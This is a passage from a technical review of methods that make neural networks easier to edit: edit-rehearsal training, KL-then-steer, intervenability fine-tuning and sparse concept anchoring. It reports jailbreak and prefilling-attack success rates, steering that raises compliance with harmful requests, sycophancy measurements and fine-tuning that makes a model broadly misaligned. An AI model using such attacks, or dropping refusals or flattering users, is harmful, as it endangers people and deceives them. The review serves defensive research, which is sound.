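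The edit starts from the average features of the support images, μ_S, and of the reference images, μ_R. The contrast μ_S − μ_R is large for features that respond to the concept and little else. One of two rules turns it into an edit direction d and a starting matrix W₀:

- *Top-8 units*: d is 1 for the eight features with the largest contrast and 0 for all others, and W₀ is the current W. The edit changes only 16 weights.
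- *Feature direction*: d is the whole contrast, scaled to length 1. The rule first erases what every class reads along that direction, so W₀ = W − (Wd)dᵀ.

Both rules then add βd to the target class's row and subtract it from the source class's row:

W′ = W₀ + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

The vectors e_t and e_y simply select the two rows. For an image x, the target's score rises by β·dᵀf(x) and the source's falls by the same amount, so the margin between them shifts by 2β·dᵀf(x). The step size β is the smallest that makes the target class lead by a margin δ on the support images, on average:

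β = (m + δ) / (2·μ_Sᵀd)

Here m is the source class's average lead on those images under W₀, and δ is 1. To avoid extreme steps, the method treats any alignment μ_Sᵀd below 0.1 as 0.1 and keeps β between 0 and 10.

An example with invented numbers shows what a prepared network gains. Suppose the source class leads by 3 and the support images align with the edit direction by 2. The step is then (3 + 1) / (2 × 2) = 1. For an unrelated image that aligns with the direction by 0.2, the edit shifts the margin by 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. In a second network, the support images align by only 0.5, so the step is (3 + 1) / (2 × 0.5) = 4 and the margin of the same unrelated image shifts by 1.6. If the source class led by 1 on that image before the edit, the image keeps its label in the first network but not in the second.

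Training lowers a loss with three parts:

L_CE + λ_e · average over query images of CE(W′f(x) + b, t) + λ_l · average over reference images of KL(p ‖ p′)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability. The first part is the ordinary loss on the training labels. The second is high when the edited network fails to put the query images in the target class. The third compares the predictions before the edit, p, with those after it, p′, on images that the edit should not affect.

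The rehearsed edit changes only the head, but gradients reach every layer through β and, under the second rule, through the direction d. Training can therefore reshape the features so that each concept is easy to distinguish by a few units or a single direction. Rehearsal adds 32 images to each training batch of 64. A formula computes the edit, so it needs no inner gradient steps, unlike the edits in Editable Neural Networks.

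### Testing with language-model editors

Ropinski and Kranz then had five language models edit prepared and unprepared networks. Each model received the new labels for five or eight support images, along with the network's responses to those images and to 64 reference images, but not the images themselves. It could run the network 20 times, read weights 30 times and make 8 edits anywhere in the network, without gradients. It wasn't told how the network had been trained.

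The experiments used three kinds of request. Relabelling moved a bird species (in the Waterbirds dataset) or a fine-grained category (in CIFAR-100) to another class. Confusion fixes, on CIFAR-100 and Entity-30, stopped a network from mistaking one class for another. Subgroup fixes, on PACS, corrected sketches that the network had misclassified. Combining these requests and datasets with different network architectures gave nine settings. The researchers scored 2,663 edit processes, including pilots and follow-up experiments. The net score is success minus side effects, both measured on images that were not available to the editor.

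They compared four ways of training: standard training, Edit-Ready Training, an adapted version of Editable Neural Networks that rehearses gradient steps on the head alone, and label smoothing. Label smoothing trains the network to put 80% of its probability on the correct class and spread the other 20% over all classes. This makes the scores less extreme, so a smaller edit may be enough to change a prediction.

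These are the net scores for the two main editors, with Astra's first and Opus's second:

| Setting | Standard | Label smoothing | Editable Neural Networks | Edit-Ready Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel, Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Relabel, Waterbirds, vision transformer | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| Relabel, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
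| Relabel, CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| Fix confusion, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| Fix confusion, CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| Fix confusion, Entity-30, ResNet-50 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Fix subgroup, PACS, ResNet-18 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
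| Fix subgroup, PACS, vision transformer | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| **Mean** | **0.63 / 0.60** | **0.63 / 0.65** | **0.71 / 0.68** | **0.74 / 0.72** |

Edit-Ready Training has the highest mean for both editors, 0.12 above standard training, a statistically significant gain across the paired edits. Its lead over Editable Neural Networks is only 0.03 for Astra and 0.04 for Opus, and neither is significant (p = 0.10 and 0.07). The evidence that rehearsing edits helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its particular rules improve on the gradient steps Editable Neural Networks used in 2020.

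Most of the gain comes from three settings where standard networks were hard to edit, the two on Waterbirds and the one on Entity-30. For Opus, Edit-Ready Training raised the score on the Waterbirds vision transformer from 0.33 to 0.76. On CIFAR-100 relabelling and PACS, standard networks were already easy to edit, and preparation made little difference on average. So a developer could try a few edits on a standard network first, and prepare a new one only if those edits go badly.

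### Why the prepared networks did better

As the worked example predicts, Opus made smaller edits to prepared networks on Waterbirds with ResNet-18, where its typical change to the head was about five times larger in standard networks. But smaller edits did not bring fewer side effects. On the Waterbirds vision transformer, Opus's success rate rose from 39% in standard networks to 85% in prepared ones, and side effects rose from 5.9% to 8.5%. The other two hard settings show the same pattern. An editor can check the reference images and hold back when the network's predictions on them begin to change, so difficulty in editing a network probably leads mainly to failed edits rather than side effects.

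The gains on Waterbirds may come partly from finer labels. The task is only to tell two classes of bird apart, but rehearsal needs species labels to build its practice requests, so the prepared networks learned from those labels too. They were also 4 to 7 points more accurate before any edit. In an earlier comparison, which used scripted editors instead of language models, adding species labels to ordinary training raised the net score on Waterbirds from 0.36 to 0.55, while Edit-Ready Training reached 0.76. The labels alone might therefore account for nearly half of the gain.

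The Entity-30 result is stronger evidence that rehearsal helps, because the prepared and standard networks were about equally accurate. The gains were 0.33 for Astra and 0.30 for Opus. The editors were also fixing confusions, although training had rehearsed only relabelling.

Label smoothing can't explain the large gains either, because Ropinski and Kranz combined it with rehearsal only on CIFAR-100 and PACS. On its own, it improved the net score by 0.19 with scripted editors, almost as much as Edit-Ready Training (0.22) and Editable Neural Networks (0.24). With language models as editors, the average gain was zero for Astra and a non-significant 0.05 for Opus, and label smoothing made Astra's edits significantly worse in two settings. Scripted editors are much cheaper to run, but here their results poorly predicted how much a preparation would help a language model make edits. Dropout showed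 no effect in the same scripted comparison, although it had made language models harder to edit with MEND.

Most of the benefit of rehearsal carried over to concepts that the networks had not practised on, at least for other birds in the same dataset. In the main Waterbirds results, the practice requests left out the species that the editors moved, though images of those species stayed in the training data under their original labels. Edit-Ready Training still beat standard training by 0.23 for Astra and 0.29 for Opus, averaged over the two architectures. When the networks had practised on those species, Opus scored a further 0.08 higher and Astra about the same.

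The rehearsed edit doesn't have to match the real one closely. Ropinski and Kranz tried seven variants on Waterbirds, such as using more units, taking larger steps or adding a gradient-step rule, and none reliably changed Opus's score. Rehearsal seems to make features easier to edit from the head in general, which would also explain why Editable Neural Networks did nearly as well.

A language model's successful edit doesn't prove that the model understood the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that the model may have found by trial and error an edit that improves a benchmark. The limit of eight edits restricts trial and error, and a follow-up experiment allowed only one edit. In that experiment, Opus still scored 0.56 on Waterbirds networks with Edit-Ready Training, against 0.38 on standard ones.

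### Limits of the evidence

Two weaker open-weight editors, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, did not benefit reliably from any preparation. Gemma left the weights untouched in 135 of 251 edit processes, so some of its failures had nothing to do with the network. A third open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was a capable editor, but Edit-Ready Training raised its mean only from 0.67 to 0.70, which is within the noise. None of the three attempted Entity-30, where the main editors gained a lot, so their averages may understate what preparation can do. Even so, developers should test a prepared network with the editor they plan to use.

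Edits still lowered overall test accuracy with every kind of training. The average drop was 3 to 4 points, which is large for an edit that moves one bird species. The first edit caused most of the loss, and later edits reversed part of it. *WeightBench* (2026), a separate benchmark for language-model editors, likewise found that these editors lack the precision to patch networks without collateral damage.

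The net score also leaves out any accuracy lost through preparation, because it measures side effects against the network as it was just before the edit. On PACS with the vision transformer, Opus scored 0.80 with Edit-Ready Training and 0.81 with standard training. But the prepared network's accuracy fell from 85.0% to about 78% during editing, while the standard network's fell from 90.0% to about 86%.

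Most comparisons within a setting use only eight or nine requests, so they can detect only large differences. Most settings also had only one trained network per method, although repeat runs with different random seeds suggest that this matters little.

The experiments cover only image classifiers, each edited for a single request. A classifier's head has one row per class, which gives an editor an obvious place to redirect a concept. Facts in a language model have no such row, and editors like ROME change layers in the middle of the network. Ropinski and Kranz tried once to rehearse an edit below the head, on Waterbirds with ResNet-18. Opus scored 0.61 on the resulting network and 0.73 on the version trained by rehearsing only head edits, a difference that could be due to chance.

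## Training a model for interventions on its activations

A developer can also train a model for edits that change its activations instead of its weights. These edits are easier to build into training because adding a vector is a simple differentiable operation and needs no practice weight update. Two methods from 2024 fine-tune a network for such edits after its normal training. KL-then-steer reduces how much steering changes a language model's ordinary answers, while fine-tuning for intervenability increases how much correcting a concept improves a classifier's predictions. Of the two editing terms in the co-design loss, KL-then-steer uses only the side-effect term and fine-tuning for intervenability uses only the success term.

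### KL-then-steer

Steering strong enough to change a chatbot's behaviour often makes its other answers worse. This is unsurprising, because the model wasn't trained on such activations. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B-Chat so that steering would do less harm to its other answers. They wanted developers to be able to make a deployed model more cautious when a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safety training) appears, without retraining the model each time.

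Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a steering vector v. Pick an undesirable concept at random, such as crime or anger, and take 5 to 10 sentences about it, each paired with a sentence about something harmless, such as tennis. The average difference between their activations is v.
2. Multiply v by a random strength k, which can be positive or negative, and add the result to the activations while the model processes an ordinary, benign request.
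3. Compare the steered model's next-token probabilities with those of the original, unsteered model, and adjust the weights to bring them closer.
4. In 12.5% of batches, leave the vector out, so that the model also keeps matching the original when nobody steers it.

With p_θ for the model in training and p₀ for the original, the loss is

average over v, k and x of KL( p_θ(· | x, steered by kv) ‖ p₀(· | x) )

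Taken to its limit, this loss would make steering useless, since a model that never responds to a vector has no side effects. Stickland and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen because the training requests come from a general chat dataset. The model learns to give its usual answers to requests like those, but the loss doesn't directly train its response to jailbreaks, which look very different. Training also uses different vectors, taken from contrasts like crime and tennis, while the one used in deployment comes from pairs of refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests.

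They measured answer quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10. They also tried ten known jailbreak formats and a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefilling success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
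| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

At a strength of 0.5, the KL-then-steer model resisted jailbreaks about as well as the original model did at 0.75, and its answers scored much higher (6.43 against 4.67). But steering at 0.5 did almost nothing against prefilling, where the rate fell only from 90% to 88%, a difference of one request out of 50. At 0.75, the two models were equally robust and the KL-then-steer model scored half a point higher, though both wrote much worse than they did without steering.

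The last row of the table weakens the case for steering in general. Fifty minutes of ordinary fine-tuning on better and worse answers to the same requests cut jailbreaks further than any steering strength in the table, with the same MT-Bench score as the KL-then-steer model at 0.5. Adding the KL-then-steer weights and a little steering lowered the jailbreak success rate only slightly further, to 13.5%. Stickland and colleagues therefore recommend steering as an addition to fine-tuning. Steering has the advantage that a developer can swap the vector or change its strength for each request.

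The method looks better on a task that it wasn't trained for. Stickland and colleagues steered the same fine-tuned model against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They gave it multiple-choice questions along with a randomly chosen answer that the user claimed to prefer. Steering at a strength of 1 reduced how often the original model picked the user's answer from 71% to 41%, and how often the KL-then-steer model did from 68% to 35%. At that strength, the original model answered 37% of the questions correctly and the KL-then-steer model 41%. So the fine-tuning didn't weaken the wanted effect, even with a new kind of vector.

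It is less clear why the sycophancy vector survives. A question with a suggested answer looks much more like an ordinary chat request than a jailbreak does, so the argument about unfamiliar prompts is weaker here. The vector may survive because it points in a different direction from the training vectors, but the results don't settle this.

Llama 2 and many of the jailbreaks date from 2023, so the direction of these results is more likely to hold for current models than the size of the effects.

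### Fine-tuning for intervenability

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider a doctor who sees on a chest X-ray that a classifier has missed a fluid build-up, and who wants to correct the classifier and get a better prediction. *Concept bottleneck* models allow this by design, because their predictions must pass through a layer of units that stand for named concepts. An ordinary classifier has no such layer, so the correction first has to be converted into a change in its activations.

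Split the network at some layer into an earlier part h and a later part g, so that z = h(x) are the activations and g(z) is the prediction. A correction then takes three steps:

1. Train a *probe* q, a small classifier that predicts the concepts from z. This needs a modest set of examples with concept labels.
2. Given the user's concept values c′, search for new activations z′ that the probe reads as c′ but that stay close to z. The search minimises λ·L_concept(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′), where λ sets how much agreement with the user counts against staying close.
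3. Feed z′ into the rest of the network and return g(z′).

With a linear probe, the change from z to z′ is a weighted sum of the probe's directions, one for each concept. The correction is therefore a form of steering, but with a vector computed separately for each input. Each correction affects only that input, so the doctor would have to correct the same mistake again on the next X-ray.

Laguna and colleagues define *intervenability* as how much corrections reduce the prediction loss on average:

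average over x, y and c′ of [ L(g(z), y) − L(g(z′), y) ]

Maximising this directly would let a network score well by making its uncorrected predictions worse, so they drop the first term and train the later layers to lower L(g(z′), y), the loss after the correction. They freeze the earlier layers, so z and the probe stay the same. Since z′ doesn't depend on any weight that is changing, this amounts to ordinary supervised training of the later layers on corrected activations.

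The experiments simulated the user by setting concepts to their true values, and compared the fine-tuned networks with unprepared ones and with concept bottleneck models. On synthetic data where 30 concepts fully determined the answer, corrections helped a bottleneck model much more than an unprepared network. Fine-tuning closed most of that gap, and corrections still had a clear effect with about 50 labelled examples. When the answer also depended on 90 hidden concepts, the bottleneck model did worse than the unprepared network because it could use only its 30 concepts to predict the answer. The fine-tuned network also did better than the bottleneck model, and it responded better to corrections than the unprepared network.

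On photographs of 50 animal species with 85 labelled attributes, the fine-tuned network did slightly better than the bottleneck model, though all the methods did well on this easy task. Laguna and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10, with attributes that GPT-3 proposed and an image–text model labelled. Fine-tuning again beat the alternatives, but they had no full bottleneck model for comparison, because the network was built on Stable Diffusion and retraining it would have taken too much computation.

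For the X-rays, the task was to say whether an image showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 labels such as fracture and pneumonia. The correct values of these labels nearly determine the answer, yet correcting them didn't help the network at all before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, corrections helped it more than they helped the bottleneck model. The comparison, if anything, favoured the bottleneck model, which learned from concept labels on the whole training set, while fine-tuning used only the validation set, an eighth of the size.

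Without corrections, networks predicted about as well after fine-tuning as before. Laguna and colleagues measured this by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.808 on the X-rays and fell from 0.879 to 0.873 on CIFAR-10. In tests on the animal photographs without fine-tuning, correcting the concepts that the probe was least sure about improved predictions faster than correcting random ones.

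### Later work on the model itself

Few researchers have since trained the model, as both of these methods do. Most recent work keeps the model frozen and improves the vector. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the vector together with its strength and add it only to a few tokens of the prompt. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) optimises the vector with a divergence penalty much like the one in KL-then-steer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others and still found widespread side effects in all three models it tested.

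The closest successor to KL-then-steer changes one layer of the model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace a single feed-forward layer with a *transcoder*, a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. The hope is that concepts overlap less in the wider layer. They train the replacement while steering it with a temporary vector, and add up three losses with equal weight:

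- a target loss, which is low when steering produces the wanted behaviour;
- a protection loss, the divergence from the original model's answers to harmful requests while the steering is on;
- a fidelity loss, the divergence from the original model when the steering is off.

The replacement is then frozen, the temporary vector is discarded, and new steering vectors are computed in the usual ways. The loss has a success term and a side-effect term.

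The wanted behaviour was corrigibility, meaning a stated willingness to accept correction, and the side effect was weaker refusals. For vectors optimised only for corrigibility, the first number below is the average probability of the corrigible answer, and the second is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. The requests came from three datasets that Yu and colleagues had kept out of training.

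| Condition | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsteered | 77.1% / 11.4% | 76.7% / 17.2% | 73.2% / 10.9% |
| Original, steered | 79.7% / 42.5% | 74.1% / 20.4% | 82.0% / 35.0% |
| Replacement, unsteered | 78.5% / 10.9% | 79.3% / 16.3% | 78.2% / 11.1% |
| Replacement, steered | 79.6% / 14.4% | 84.7% / 15.4% | 84.1% / 12.9% |

Steering for corrigibility badly damaged refusals in the two original Gemma models, and the replacement prevented nearly all of the damage. Protecting refusals through the vector alone worked much less well on these models. With OPIUM, which adds a protection term when computing the vector, the original Gemma-3-12B still complied with 26.3% of harmful requests. On Llama, OPIUM already kept compliance close to the unsteered level, and the replacement had no clear further benefit.

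Some of the improvement on Gemma may come from weaker steering. The replacement is already more corrigible before steering, and steering adds less to it. On Gemma-3-12B, steering raised the probability of the corrigible answer by about 9 points in the original and 6 in the replacement. On Gemma-3-4B, the increases were 2.6 and 1.1 points. On Llama, steering lowered this probability in the original but raised it in the replacement. The replacement differs from the original in both the layer's architecture and its training, so the comparison can't show how much the training contributes.

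Yu and colleagues trained the replacement on corrigibility and then steered for the same trait. The protection carried over to new harmful requests, but nobody knows whether it would hold if the model were steered for a different trait. KL-then-steer passed a test of that kind on an older model, using sycophancy.

### What fine-tuning can and can't repair

Billa distinguishes between a concept that is missing from the activations and one that is present but doesn't affect the output. The X-ray classifier seems to have had the second problem. A probe could partly read the findings from its activations (AUROC 0.743), but changing those activations didn't improve the prediction. Laguna and colleagues fixed this by retraining only the later layers, which learned to use information already in the activations.

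For comparison, Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict the concepts as a second task. On the synthetic data, this made the concepts easier to read, raising the probe's AUROC from 0.716 to 0.784, but corrections still helped less than after fine-tuning for intervenability, which left the AUROC at 0.716.

If the concept is missing, retraining the later layers can't help. The probe will be inaccurate, and Laguna and colleagues warn that corrections made through it are likely to be spurious and may do harm. They also point out that low intervenability isn't always a fault. A network should ignore concepts irrelevant to its task, and correcting concepts it already gets right will change little.

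Training the earlier layers too could put a missing concept into the activations. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) includes a similar experiment, which assigned a concept to each of several neurons near the end of an ordinary network and, during training, set those neurons as if they already represented their concepts. No loss trained the neurons to predict anything, but the network still learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to track their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81. This is promising, but the network was a classifier with labels for every concept. There is even less evidence for language models. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts layers of named concepts into an existing language model, but demonstrates interventions only in a brief proof of concept.

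Training a model with a steering vector present does not ensure that it will work well with that vector afterwards. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, added steering vectors while fine-tuning a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy without the vector rose to 64.1%, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they kept the vector at test time, exactly as in training, the model did worse than without it. They think the vector supplied the style of the reference answers during training, leaving the weights to learn the mathematics. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models fine-tuned to report vectors added to their activations became easier to steer and stayed more fluent when steered, but lost some general ability.

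## Placing chosen concepts at fixed directions

KL-then-steer and fine-tuning for intervenability both rely on directions that a network has formed by itself, so an editor has to find them and can't be sure that the direction found for a concept is the only one. In sparse concept anchoring, the developer picks the direction before training starts, and extra terms in the loss draw the concept towards it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) introduced the method in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* and tested it on tiny networks that reproduce colours. They reason that only a small share of a large model's knowledge bears on safety, so a developer could place a handful of concepts and let training arrange the rest.

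### The parts of the method

The test network is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. The input is a colour, given as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. The middle layer has only four or five numbers, and the task loss is the mean squared error of the rebuilt colour. Anchoring shapes the middle layer in four ways:

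1. *Unit length.* The network divides the middle-layer activations by their length, so the result, z, always has length 1. Only its direction can then carry information. The product z·v is the cosine of the angle between z and a chosen direction v.
2. *Separation.* The loss includes the average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs of examples in a batch. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 and a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.0001, so this term only spreads out activations that nearly coincide.
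3. *Anchor.* Each labelled example adds 1 − z·v, which is zero when z points exactly along v. For red, v is the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0).
4. *Repulsion.* This part is optional. Every example, labelled or not, adds z₁², which pushes it off the first axis, and max(0, −z₁), which penalises the end of the axis opposite red.

The weight on each term changes during training. When Fraser and Wielopolski used repulsion, they made it strong at first to clear the axis. The anchor term dominated from about step 200, and the z₁² term had almost vanished by step 750 of 1,500. They tuned these schedules by hand while watching the colours move, and couldn't find fixed weights that worked.

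The labels are few and noisy. Pure red is labelled "red" only 8% of the time, and an orange with half as much green as red only 0.8% of the time. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label, or about 0.09%. But the training examples are repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours, and pure red alone appears nearly 190 times. A concept in ordinary text takes far more varied forms, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many labelled passages a language model would need.

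### Steering needs a known direction

To steer the network away from red, Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the red component from the middle-layer activations:

z′ = z − (z·v)v

For pure red, almost nothing is left, and the second half of the network has to fall back on its built-in constants. If these produce a middle grey, the error on red should be

⅓[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = 0.25

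The measured error for red rose from 0 to 0.28. For the six other listed colours (lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white), it stayed the same to two decimal places. Colours close to red got partly worse. The subtraction removes a piece of length z·v, so the squared error should grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red. In the reported network, that rule explained 99% of the variation in error. Across 60 networks with different random starting weights, it explained 95% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the result doesn't depend on one favourable set of starting weights.

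### Deletion needs exclusive use of it

A developer has to apply steering every time the network runs, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out. To make the removal permanent, Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed all the weights in the same network that write to or read from the first axis. This destroyed red, but also cyan.

| Rise in error | Anchor only: steering | Anchor only: deletion | Anchor and repulsion: steering | Anchor and repulsion: deletion |
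|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cyan, which has full green and blue and no red, is the opposite of red. The anchor term had put red at one end of the first axis, and nothing stopped the network from putting cyan at the other end. Removing that axis therefore left very little of cyan's activation. The network then rescaled the remainder to length 1, so it pointed in a more or less arbitrary direction. A random colour has an expected error of ⅓ when the right answer is either red or cyan, so the measured error of 0.34 means the edit removed cyan as thoroughly as red.

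Steering had left cyan intact in the same network, although the formula above would remove a component at either end of the axis. This is probably because the strength of the subtraction, as given in the paper's appendix, depends on max(0, z·v) and is therefore zero for any colour on cyan's side. Steering can be limited to inputs that point towards red, whereas zeroing weights affects every input that uses the axis, at either end.

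The repulsion terms fixed the problem by reserving the axis. In the new network, deletion raised the error on red by 0.34 and did not change the error on cyan or the other colours. But this network also had a fifth number in its middle layer and a different set of hidden layers, so the repulsion terms may not explain all of the improvement. The fifth number may matter because four numbers with a fixed total length leave only three free to vary. A colour needs all three, which leaves little room to reserve an axis for red.

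Deletion requires that a concept have exclusive use of its axes, however that comes about. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined all vivid colours to a plane made of two axes, without any repulsion, and then deleted both axes. The errors on the vivid colours they list rose by 0.16 to 0.33, while black, grey and white stayed intact because the greys happened to use the other axes. Training sometimes keeps an axis exclusive by accident, but a developer who plans to delete something can't count on that.

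Similarly, ROME's edits spill over to other subjects because the subjects' keys overlap. Repulsion reduces this kind of overlap during training, but only for a location chosen in advance.

Deletion was also less reliable than steering. The corresponding rule for deletion, which uses the cube of similarity instead of the square, explained 86% of the variation in error on average across 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. It explained 98% for the network in the table, which Fraser and Wielopolski chose by narrowing the 60 runs to those with the best trade-offs between selectivity and two training losses, then taking the most selective. This choice made little difference for steering, but it means that the zeros in the last column are a best case for deletion. Fraser later wrote in *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring* (2026), a project page on the research-funding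 site Manifund, that the variation between runs goes away if the editor also specifies what the deleted colour should turn into.

Nobody has reported a relearning test on these networks. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that the tidy layout might even help an attacker by revealing which colours were deleted, because those colours may leave unusually small activations before the network rescales them.

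### Whether the network puts the concept somewhere else

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, objects to constraints of this kind in general. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't fight gradient descent. In its example, a developer trains a model on mathematics written in pirate slang, and tries to teach it the mathematics without the slang by removing the "pirate" direction from every gradient. According to the essay, this fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech.

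A little algebra makes that plausible. If g is the gradient and v the forbidden direction (with length 1), the developer trains on g − (g·v)v instead. For a small step, the drop in the loss is proportional to

g · [g − (g·v)v] = ‖g‖² − (g·v)²

This is positive unless g lies entirely along v. Training on the data still rewards pirate speech, so each step makes some progress towards it using the thousands of directions that remain available.

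The essay gives no measurements, but later work from the same company does. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained image and language models, the largest with 32 billion weights, with penalties based on concepts in their activations. They report that a penalised concept can move to a different direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in a nonlinear form. For example, projecting a concept out of an image model's activations can leave it in the way the activations vary together, where a quadratic probe can detect it but a linear one cannot. In most of their settings, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept. The model could therefore still be monitored, but deleting the original direction might not remove the concept.

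The objection doesn't hold for every constraint. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on bad advice in a narrow area, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions broadly misaligned. Removing a small set of "reckless persona" directions from the gradient had no effect, as Goodfire would predict. Removing the same directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect. So a constraint that opposes the training signal can work if it blocks the activations themselves. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

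Anchoring mostly avoids this conflict. Fraser argues in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026) that the method never discourages a network from representing a concept and only influences where the network represents it. This is true of the anchor term. If all the middle-layer activations of a colour network are rotated by the same angle, the next layer's weights can undo the rotation exactly, so the rebuilt colours are identical. The task loss is therefore the same whichever direction represents red, and the anchor term picks one of many equally good arrangements.

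The reply applies less well to the repulsion terms. They push every example off the reserved axis, including red, which is why their weight has to fade before the anchor can pull red into place. They also force the network to represent cyan elsewhere. The developer wants that re-expression, and it does little harm as long as the network has room. With many reserved directions it might not have room, and Fraser and Wielopolski don't know how many concepts a network can take before its performance on the task suffers.

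A bigger worry is that the network may also represent the concept somewhere other than v. The anchor term trains labelled examples to point along v, but it doesn't penalize a second copy elsewhere. In the colour network, unit length rules out a second copy for pure red, because if z equals v, every other coordinate is zero. The activations for a sentence about explosives can't lie entirely along v, because they also have to encode grammar, tone and everything else in the sentence. A transformer also has many layers and token positions, with connections that skip past each layer, so an editor could delete the anchored copy while later layers go on using another one. Nadaf found something similar when editing weights after training. Three such edits left the misaligned tendency in place, and in the clearest case about 97% of the activation pattern behind it formed again in the subspace the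 edit had cleared.

After a developer deletes a concept, further training on any data that rewards it will push the network to learn it again, and anchoring does nothing to prevent this.

### Tests on transformers

No one seems to have tested Sparse Concept Anchoring on a model of natural language. Fraser has started with small transformers that learn equations such as "red + blue = purple", from a vocabulary of 216 colours. Each label marks a whole equation as containing something red, without indicating which token is red. These labels imitate the ones a developer could realistically get for text, such as "this paragraph is about protein synthesis".

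The first attempt put red where Fraser intended but moved all the other colours with it. Adding the repulsion term kept other colours off the axis, and taking a soft minimum over the tokens in each equation concentrated the pull on whichever token was already closest to the anchor, so training didn't need labels for the red token's position. The models still mixed colours about as accurately as models without an anchor. Fraser also found that the anchor term didn't need a schedule, but replacing the repulsion schedule with a constant weight of the same total strength gave worse results.

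These experiments show that a developer can choose where a transformer represents a concept. They don't yet show that an edit there works, because Fraser had not tried to steer or delete the anchored colour as of the latest Manifund report. If the model could still complete equations with red after an editor removed the red direction from every layer, it would have to contain a second copy of the information.

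It would also test the most ambitious claim for the method, that a developer can use geometry to calculate limits on an edit's side effects before making it. In the colour networks, the calculated values were good predictions but not limits, since the measured errors on red (0.284 for steering and 0.343 for deletion) slightly exceeded them. In a transformer, a developer can use geometry to calculate how far an edit will move the activations at one layer, but the effect on the output depends on all the later layers. Ren and colleagues found that small shifts along weak directions can do a lot of harm.

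Two other lines of work have gone further with language. Gradient routing also gives a concept a known place, but does so by controlling which weights an example may update. Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), learns a direction for each of its named concepts and is steered along these directions during training. Fraser plans to anchor operations such as addition next, and then to check whether a model that can no longer complete certain equations can still judge if they are true. After that, Fraser plans to move to natural language, where sycophancy is the leading candidate for a first safety-relevant concept.

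## Models that predict by adding up concept or word-sense vectors

Even with Sparse Concept Anchoring, an edit's effect on the output depends on all the later layers. Some architectures avoid this by adding up vectors in the network's last step, one for each named concept or each meaning of a word, and computing the output from the total.

Write vᵢ for the vector of item i, aᵢ for how strongly the network uses it on a given input, and w_y for the output weights of answer y. The score of y is

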